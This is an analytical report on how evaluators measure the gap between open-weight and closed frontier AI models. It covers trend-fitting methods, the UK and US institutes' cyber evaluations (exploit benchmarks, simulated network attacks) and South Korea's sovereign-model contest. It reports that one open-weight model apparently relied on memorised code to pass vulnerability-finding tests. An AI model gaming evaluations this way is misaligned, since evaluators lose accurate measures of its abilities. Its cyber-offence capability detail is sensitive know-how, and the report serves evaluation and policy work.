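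Even among frontier models, the lag depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It beat GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which scored 153.5. If a match means a model that K2.6 has overtaken, GPT-5 is the most natural choice, and the lag is 8.4 months. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives 5.1 months. A straight line between the two models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives 6.8 months.

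CAISI also measures the lag by comparing trends. Its charts have one line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. In the V4-Pro report, CAISI concluded that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which agrees with the estimate from matching the model to GPT-5.

The two methods can give different lags. Suppose an open-weight model released on 5 June 2026 had the same score as Opus 4.6. Matching it to Opus 4.6 would give a lag of four months. But the straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 reached that score in late November 2025, so measuring against the line would give a lag of just over six months. A trend line depends less on any one release, but it can give a date when no actual model had that score.

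Epoch AI's headline figure is an average over time: since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points. An average depends less on when the latest model came out. The lag grows between open-weight releases, so an evaluator who measures it only on release days always measures it at its shortest. If GLM-5.2 was six months behind at release and no better open-weight model appeared for four months, the best open-weight model would by then match a frontier model ten months old.

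GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but they came out 8.5 months apart, more than twice the four-month lag Epoch AI gives for a gap of the same size. The number of months per point varies, so converting a gap in points into a lag requires the release dates of models with those scores.

### Where the trend starts

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted the trend only to frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because that was when frontier models began to support reasoning. It counted a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It then fitted the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models.

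The starting point matters because the slope of the trend line determines how many months a given score gap represents. A gap of 460 points is 8.5 months at 54 points a month and 11.5 months at 40. If the frontier rose more slowly before o1, including older models would flatten the line and lengthen the lag. Starting at o1 makes sense if reasoning models changed the pace of progress, but CAISI could show how much the choice matters by publishing the lag for two or three starting points.

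CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling confidence band around each line. An ordinary confidence interval gives the line's likely height on one date, but this band is wide enough to contain the whole line at once, so CAISI can reject any straight line that leaves it at any point. With ten models on the line, the band would be about 30% wider than the ordinary intervals.

The band shows the uncertainty in the line, but not how widely individual models scatter around it. It also depends on the true trend being straight. If progress comes in jumps, as the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 suggest, the band may be narrow even though the line doesn't fit any month very well.

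The set of models on the line has changed too. The V4-Pro chart compared "publicly released" models, but the caption in the GLM-5.2 report omits those words, and that report's results include the withheld Mythos Preview. A strong unreleased model near the end of the period would make the American line steeper, but it wouldn't affect a match to an older model such as GPT-5.2.

### GLM-5.2's match with GPT-5.2

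CAISI calculated GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months by matching the model with GPT-5.2. It plotted GLM-5.2's overall score in a chart but didn't print the number, so readers can't repeat the calculation as they can for V4-Pro.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed almost identically on most of the tests they shared, so their results are weak evidence that Chinese developers caught up by two months between April and June. Outside cyber security, CAISI published scores for both models on seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was ahead on five and V4-Pro on two, and the scores never differed by more than 2.1 points. On PortBench, V4-Pro was slightly ahead.

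GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out four months apart. At the earlier pace of 54 points a month, that would be worth about 220 points, or 3.5 times the odds of success on every task. The seven shared benchmarks show no advance of that size. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the hacking puzzles, against an estimated 32% for V4-Pro, but 3.5 times the odds would normally produce a much larger gap.

Changes to CAISI's suite between the two reports probably explain some of the difference. V4-Pro had trailed badly on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI dropped, and had no result on ExploitBench, which CAISI added. Without abstract reasoning, the suite covered four domains instead of five. If CAISI still weighted them equally, mathematics, where Chinese models do best, rose from 20% of the total to 25%. CAISI may also have given V4-Pro a higher score in the new fit. The drop from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that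 the gap narrowed.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar problem when METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, revised its set of tasks. Across the seven models tested on both versions, the revision stretched the differences between scores by about 21% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), rather than moving all the scores up or down together. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models tested on both versions. This is a preprint by one researcher, and seven models is a small sample, but the warning applies to any comparison of CAISI's May and July scores.

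Matching by date protects against some of this. If a new set of tests stretches the scale evenly, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 remain matched. Matching doesn't help when the new tests favour one model's particular strengths.

### More than one kind of ability

The 1PL model gives each AI model a single ability, so a stronger model should have better odds on every task. CAISI's results don't fit this assumption well. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4-Pro overall, but V4-Pro beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks. With one overall score, CAISI has to average V4-Pro's strength in mathematics with its weakness in hacking.

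CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber security, four months instead of six, when it fitted a separate IRT model to cyber tasks alone. If all the tasks measured a single ability, the two fits should agree apart from chance. The difference is a good reason to publish a lag for each domain, since a hospital worried about hacking needs a different number from a laboratory choosing a model for chemistry.

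The blog post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extended Epoch AI's index to four abilities. It cited an earlier Epoch AI analysis, "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", as evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than one dimension. An index with four abilities can better describe an AI model's uneven strengths, but it needs more data and produces no single date. Officials who want one number would have to decide how much each ability matters.

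The 1PL model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% takes about 480 points on CAISI's scale, whatever the task. Epoch AI's index drops this assumption by giving each benchmark its own slope:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for the coding benchmark WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A lucky result on a benchmark with a gentle slope should therefore count for less than the same result on a steep one.

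CAISI's version could still be right, because Epoch AI works with total scores and CAISI works with individual tasks. A benchmark can have a gentle slope simply because its tasks range from very easy to very hard, and CAISI's model can handle that range by giving each task its own difficulty. CAISI says it chose 1PL for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Others could judge that choice if CAISI published the predictive results for both 1PL and a model with varying slopes.

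### Three benchmarks with most of the influence

Saturated tests influence the score less than their weight suggests. In a 1PL model, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI being tested succeeds. This product is 0.25 when the AI succeeds half the time and 0.029 when it succeeds 97% of the time. Mathematics had a fifth of the weight in the V4-Pro evaluation, but most of its problems were too easy to show how good the strongest AIs were.

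Cyber security, software engineering and abstract reasoning therefore had more influence than the equal weights imply, and V4-Pro did worst in those domains. This is partly justified, because tests that still separate models should count for more, but it means that an "overall" score reflects little of a model's mathematical ability.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, attributed V4-Pro's large deficit to the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These three benchmarks had half the weight among the nine V4-Pro took, and each has a weakness. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample, nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. PortBench also gives partial credit, and CAISI doesn't explain how it fits partial credit into a statistical model designed for right and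 wrong answers.

Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the eight-month estimate is too high. The three benchmarks cover different skills, and V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by a similar amount on all of them. The best check would be to refit the statistical model nine times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, and publish the range of lags. The objection would be much weaker if the lag stayed between seven and nine months, but readers would need to know if leaving out ARC-AGI-2 reduced it to five.

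Brand and Lambert also object to the simple scaffolds that CAISI and Epoch AI use, and want each model tested with the coding tools its developer trained it on. They mention that someone converted Bun, a large piece of software, from one programming language to another with about a million lines of changes, although benchmarks suggest models can't yet do this kind of work. Better tools would shorten the lag only if open-weight models gained more from them than closed models did. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

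### What the margin of error covers

In February 2026, CAISI and another part of NIST published guidance on statistics for AI evaluation, summarised in NIST's *New Report*. The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a test's questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

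CAISI's results for individual benchmarks seem to use the wider margin. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles, with a margin of ±2.9 points. The usual formula for a random sample of tasks gives the same figure:

√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 0.029

This is one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The formula treats the puzzles as a sample of similar puzzles, so it leaves out uncertainty about how well hacking puzzles represent everything that might count as cyber ability, and how well the five domains represent everything a model might do. No formula can estimate that uncertainty from a single suite of tests.

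In its guidance, NIST also asks evaluators to state their statistical model and disclose its assumptions. CAISI did much of this. It named the 1PL model in both reports and mentioned the weights in its report on V4-Pro. In July it added details of the trend lines but didn't mention the weights. CAISI didn't specify in either report which method it used to fit the model or calculate the intervals.

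The fitting method could matter with only 35 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using difficulties and abilities derived from six well-known benchmarks. Traditional fitting methods sometimes failed on very large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities formed clusters. CAISI's simple statistical model estimates only one number per task, which should help, but the abilities of the AI models may well be clustered because CAISI mostly tests recent, strong ones.

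*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to investigate how much of the difference in rankings comes from measurement noise. A government evaluator that spends days on each model will never have a sample that large.

CAISI could let others check more of its work by publishing which models passed which tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that such data can show whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability or partly measures something irrelevant, such as formatting or contamination. CAISI could label the private tasks only by number, so outsiders could refit the statistical model without seeing the questions.

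### Points, percentages and a widening gap

CAISI's chart in the V4-Pro report shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Brand and Lambert pointed out that the lag on Epoch AI's index had also been fairly stable, staying between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1. Like CAISI, Epoch AI uses a form of IRT, so the disagreement probably comes more from the choice of tests than from the use of IRT.

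A gap can also widen in points while staying the same in months. If the frontier speeds up from 40 to 60 points a month and Chinese developers remain eight months behind, the gap grows from 320 points to 480. On a chart of scores the lines would move apart, even though defenders would have as much time as before.

Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gave LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between a different pair, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

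Both figures could be accurate, because percentages compress differences near the top of the scale. If a model's odds of solving a task are three times its rival's, it scores 75% when the rival scores 50%, a lead of 25 points. When the rival scores 90%, the same odds ratio gives a lead of only about six points. Converting Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% into months also requires knowing when an American model first scored about 81 on the same version of the test.

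### Release dates and finished models

Every definition of the lag depends on dates, and a developer can have a working model months before releasing it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. An open-weight model that matched o3 in October 2025 would be six months behind by the release date and ten months behind by the publication date. OpenAI may have changed o3 between the two, so using the earlier date could overstate what it had built by then.

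Open-weight developers also take some time to release a model after finishing it. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out. But a closed laboratory may hold a model back for safety tests or offer it only to selected customers, while a smaller competitor that needs attention has a reason to release quickly. The time between public releases then understates how far ahead the closed laboratory's research is.

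For defenders, the most useful date to measure the lag from is when they got access. The organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview could start preparing in April 2026, before everyone else. An evaluator who later finds an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview would therefore have to publish two lags, one for the organisations with early access and a shorter one for everyone else.

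## Measuring the gap in cyber capability

Cyber security appears to be the only field in which the British and American governments have both published tests of the same open-weight models. AISI and CAISI each tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and in July 2026 they tested Kimi K3 together. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks that each test one skill and by almost seven months on a long simulated attack.

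### Seventy short tasks

AISI calls its short tests narrow cyber tasks. Each covers a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks here so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It rates each task's difficulty by the kind of person who could typically solve it.

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
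|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cyber knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro performed comparably to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

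GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at all four difficulty levels. The breakdown by level matters because 43 of the 70 tasks are at the two easiest levels, so a model could have a good average while failing most of the hard ones. But eight expert tasks are too few for a precise comparison. If a model solves half of them, the 95% margin of error for its success rate on similar tasks is about ±35 points, compared with about ±12 points if it solves half of all 70. Giving both models the same tasks removes some of this error, but GLM-5.2 could still be somewhat weaker than Opus 4.6 on expert work without the difference showing in the results.

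V4-Pro's five-month lag is less certain. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, read AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to about eight months.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison over time fairer, but AISI didn't name the 2025 models or publish their scores, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed.

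### A simulated attack on a company

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

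On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this range was therefore at least seven months, and AISI's published results don't give an upper limit. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months excludes this result.

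The range results also weaken the evidence that the gap is closing, because GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is within the six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025. The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from the short tasks.

Long attacks can expose differences between models that short tasks miss, because small weaknesses compound over many steps. If a model has the same chance, p, of completing each step, and a run ends at its first failure, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p³² and the average number completed is p + p² + … + p³². The values of p in the table reproduce the averages that UK AISI and CAISI reported in July for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading US models.

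| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 92.3% | 11 | 8% |
| 95.8% | 17 | 25% |
| 99.3% | 28.5 | 80% |

A model that rarely finishes would usually finish if its chance of passing each step were seven percentage points higher. On a short test, a difference that small would be hard to distinguish from random variation. The calculation is a simplification because models can retry a step and because, as TechInformed noted, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

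However, this effect can't produce a longer lag by itself. If GLM-5.2 were as good as Opus 4.6 at every step, the two models would get equally far. GLM-5.2 must be slightly worse at individual steps in a way the short tasks didn't detect, or worse at something that only long attacks require, such as keeping track of a plan. Chance might also have lowered its result. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so a drop of one Anthropic release was enough to lengthen the lag from four months to almost seven.

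AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. Ten runs on one range are also less informative than ten different tasks, since every run has the same obstacles. If GLM-5.2 lacks knowledge that step 12 requires, it will stall there every time, even if it could get through many other networks. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, which makes it less likely that a single obstacle like this explains the result but doesn't rule it out.

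Lyptus Research, a private group, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, which falls between AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, Lyptus used 291 tasks to measure models' time horizons, meaning the longest tasks they can handle, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The longest horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a 5.7-month lag means that open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can.

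The estimate may depend on the token budget, since GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from two million to ten million tokens.

### CAISI's result for GLM-5.2

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. It calculated each model's cyber score from ExploitBench, the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles and two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The best evidence for the four-month figure is that the two institutes reached the same result with different tests. But both used mostly short tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would keep up with Opus 4.6 in a long attack.

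CAISI's published results for individual benchmarks are not enough to confirm the match. CAISI didn't publish an ExploitBench score for Opus 4.6. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, compared with the 46% CAISI had earlier given Opus 4.6. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain the difference, but the scores are not evidence that GLM-5.2 had fully caught up.

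| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was much further behind the strongest closed models than a four-month lag might suggest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after releasing Opus 4.6, yet Mythos Preview achieved more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

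This makes it risky to use the four-month lag as a forecast. If open-weight models stay four months behind the closed models' trend line, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, about eleven months after its announcement. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to measure how far the model could get towards exploiting each of 41 known browser flaws. CAISI's version awards up to 16 points per flaw, and the model's score is the percentage of available points it earns.

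The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. If all 16 points are available for every flaw, those scores equal about five points per flaw for K3, four for GLM-5.2 and twelve for the US models.

The difference is larger at the top level, where the model can run any code it chooses on the target. The leading US models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 and GLM-5.2 never reached it. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 therefore came entirely from partial progress. Even with no top-level successes on the 41 flaws, K3's true rate of reaching that level on similar flaws could be as high as about 7%.

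UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert K3's results into a time lag. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they also didn't name the US models behind the average. That average, 76.2%, is well above the 57.2% Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's earlier tests, so the comparison probably included newer models. Without the models' names and release dates, readers can't tell how many months the gap represents.

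CAISI's earlier results suggest that K3, released in mid-July, was roughly three to five months behind the leading closed models. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which both institutes had matched with Opus 4.6 (released in February), but scored below CAISI's earlier result for GPT-5.5 (released in April). The estimate assumes that the two rounds of ExploitBench are comparable, and that GLM-5.2 would match Opus 4.6 on exploit development as well as on cyber tasks in general. K3 could score far below the leading models despite being only a few months behind them, because closed models had improved so quickly since April.

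### One completion in ten runs

On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs.

The average barely reflects K3's one completed run. Ten runs averaging 17 steps total 170 steps, and the completed run accounts for 32 of them. The other nine averaged about 15, so the full completion raised the average by less than two steps. A model that stopped at step 17 every time would have the same average as K3 but would never finish the attack.

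For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the chance of finishing is more important than the average. One success in ten suggests a rate of 10%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.3% to 45%. This is the exact binomial interval, whose limits are the rates at which a result as high or as low as one in ten would have a 2.5% chance of occurring:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.3%

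(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 45%

At a 45% success rate per attempt, an attacker would need two attempts for a better than even chance of success. At 10%, the attacker would need seven, and at 0.3%, more than 200.

K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two closed models that completed it most often did so in six and seven. K3 is probably less reliable than they are. If two models were equally reliable, results as far apart as one and seven out of ten would occur only about 2% of the time. Results as far apart as one and six would occur about 6% of the time, so the comparison with the model that succeeded six times is less conclusive.

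Ten runs can also miss a real ability. A model that finishes 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten runs. If K3 had been slightly unluckier, UK AISI and CAISI would have reported no completions for a model that can sometimes attack a small company's network without human help. More runs would be worthwhile when a model gets close to finishing.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) identifies Mythos Preview, a closed model, as the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April. K3 completed it about three months later. This lag is shorter than the average number of steps would suggest, but it is based on a single run.

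### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for the earlier score. If the later score had a similar error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, and a change of three points or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Both tests used the same 41 flaws, so the choice of flaws can't explain the increase either.

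A change in how the institutes ran or scored the test is therefore more likely. CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in AISI's Inspect toolkit and switched on a feature called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't say whether UK AISI and CAISI used the same version and settings, or which of them ran the test.

The change has little effect on the comparison between K3 and GLM-5.2 if both joint scores came from the same set-up. It matters more for comparisons between K3's 32.2% and CAISI's earlier scores for closed models. If the new set-up raised every score by three points, K3 would have scored about 29% in the old one. That is still above GLM-5.2 and below Opus 4.8, so the rough lag of three to five months would stay the same.

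### Networks without defenders

Because "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, a model can complete it using methods that a security team would notice and stop. Its designers also built a route through the network for the model to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems when someone directs it and gives it access to the network.

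Results on a harder range show how much this limitation matters. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted attack route. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had expected no public model to complete it in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12.

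OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Yet it had the best result on "The Last Ones" in AISI's July comparison, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported. A model can almost master the easier range and still fail completely on a better-protected network. K3's single completion is little evidence of how it would do on Zero Energy, and AISI has published no Zero Energy results for any open-weight model.

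Even Zero Energy can't show whether a model could avoid detection. It had automatic protection on its computers but nobody to respond to an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

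However, many real organisations are easier targets than Zero Energy. Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many companies' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A small business with old software and nobody watching for alarms might resemble "The Last Ones" more closely.

The lack of defenders in the ranges may also affect the measured lag. If closed models are better at avoiding detection, open-weight models would be further behind in practice than on the ranges. If defenders detect every model equally quickly, all models would do worse and the lag might hardly change. AISI and CAISI have published no test of open-weight models that could show which is true.

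Diario TI also reported that Haigh expects open-weight models to have the capability shown on Zero Energy during 2027. If they trail by AISI's figure of four to seven months, they would reach it between January and April 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. This estimate is consistent with Haigh's forecast, but it assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce this jump as quickly as they reproduced earlier, smaller ones.

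### Newer open-weight models

Moonshot has since released K3's weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August, but it contains only tests they ran before the release. As of early December, neither institute appears to have published a test of the released weights, or any cyber results for the newer GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. The official evidence on open-weight models therefore seems to stop in July, and closed frontier models have advanced considerably since then.

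Private groups have tested some of the newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and estimates that it lags closed models by six to seven months. AISI and CAISI found a shorter lag of four months for GLM-5.2, on mostly short tasks. The gap may have widened after the closed models' advances in April, but Epoch AI uses different benchmarks, so the two estimates can't establish a trend.

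The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's released weights on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Irregular also found a problem that could make open-weight models look better than they are. It planted flaws in open-source software and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what has changed without working out why the change is dangerous, even with internet access cut off. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code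 in the same way, so the effect on the lag depends on which models benefit more.

Another private test suggests a much smaller gap than ExploitBench did. Vals, a company that tests AI models, ran attacks on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and the best OpenAI system, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The OpenAI system's odds of success were about 1.6 times DeepSeek's, whereas the leading US models' odds on ExploitBench were about 6.7 times K3's. The tests, models and scoring all differ, and The Geek doesn't specify the DeepSeek version, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

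Future lags may also depend on what developers choose to release. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot reported that the model still beat its predecessor on the company's own cyber test. If other developers also remove such data, the measured lag will grow even if their ability to build cyber-capable models does not fall behind.

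## Scoring the small developers a government funds

Governments also compare smaller developers with the frontier when deciding which to support. South Korea has done so since June 2025 in a contest nicknamed "Dokpamo" in Korean. The contestants are competing to build a "sovereign" foundation model, a large general-purpose model that Korean companies develop and control. They have far less computing power than the leading American laboratories, although some belong to very large companies. In the second half of 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to give each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at a cost of 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*).

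### From fifteen applicants to three

The ministry wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as global models released in the previous six months, as Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported when applications opened. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to drop one every six months.

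It announced the first results in January 2026. The score was out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for ratings by 49 experienced AI users, including heads of start-ups. The ministry agreed the method with the five teams and a state agency, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency. DigitalToday gives the breakdown of the 40 benchmark points:

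- 10 for tests from another state body, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which worked with Korea's AI Safety Institute on the reliability and safety questions
- 20 for 13 internationally known benchmarks
- 10 for five benchmarks that compared each team's model with a leading foreign model the team had named as its target

A team can improve its result in the last category by naming a weaker target. LG and Upstage both got all 10 points. According to a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said some teams had reached "100% or more" of their targets' performance but were still behind the world's best models. On the 13 common benchmarks, LG had the highest score, with only 14.4 of 20 points.

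LG came first overall with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI, which had a low benchmark score. It also eliminated Naver Cloud because of where part of its model came from, although its scores had put it in the top four.

### The dispute over origin

The contest's rules define an independent model as one that a Korean team has designed and pre-trained itself, rather than a foreign model with some further training. When the teams presented their models in December 2025, some were accused of plagiarism over open-source code and encoders, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). An encoder is the part of a model that turns images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process.

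The ten experts checked each team's technical report and training logs. A training log can reveal copied weights because it records how a model's errors change during training. A model with random initial weights starts out predicting almost at random, while one that starts from somebody else's weights usually does much better from the first step.

Naver Cloud's report stated that the team had used an existing open model's weights for its video and audio encoders, so no investigation was needed. Ryu said the team had frozen those weights rather than training them further. Naver explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model, but the evaluation had already finished, and Naver accepted the decision.

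Critics had also complained about how Upstage and SK Telecom credited earlier work. The experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming and found that both teams had designed and trained their own models.

The ministry made the rule because it wants Korea to be able to improve and run the model whatever a foreign developer does with its licence. But a frozen encoder doesn't make a model less capable, and Naver Cloud's benchmark scores were good enough to advance. In September 2026 the ministry picked a Naver Cloud consortium over one led by SK Telecom to build a cyber security model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

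A capable model poses the same risk of misuse regardless of who trained its parts. Knowing who trained them is more useful for predicting whether a developer could build its next model without help. Starting from random weights is only partial evidence of independence, because a team can still train its model on a stronger model's answers.

### The strongest model goes out

The ministry added Motif Technologies, a start-up with a very small research team, to replace Naver Cloud. It also changed the scoring so that Artificial Analysis's index of model capability supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points and the NIA tests 15. A panel of 185 members of the public joined the experienced users, whose share fell from 25 points to 15.

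In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. It held back the teams' individual scores until Motif objected and the other teams agreed to their release. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, reported these figures:

| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, raw score | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
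| Artificial Analysis index (25 points) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Experienced AI users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
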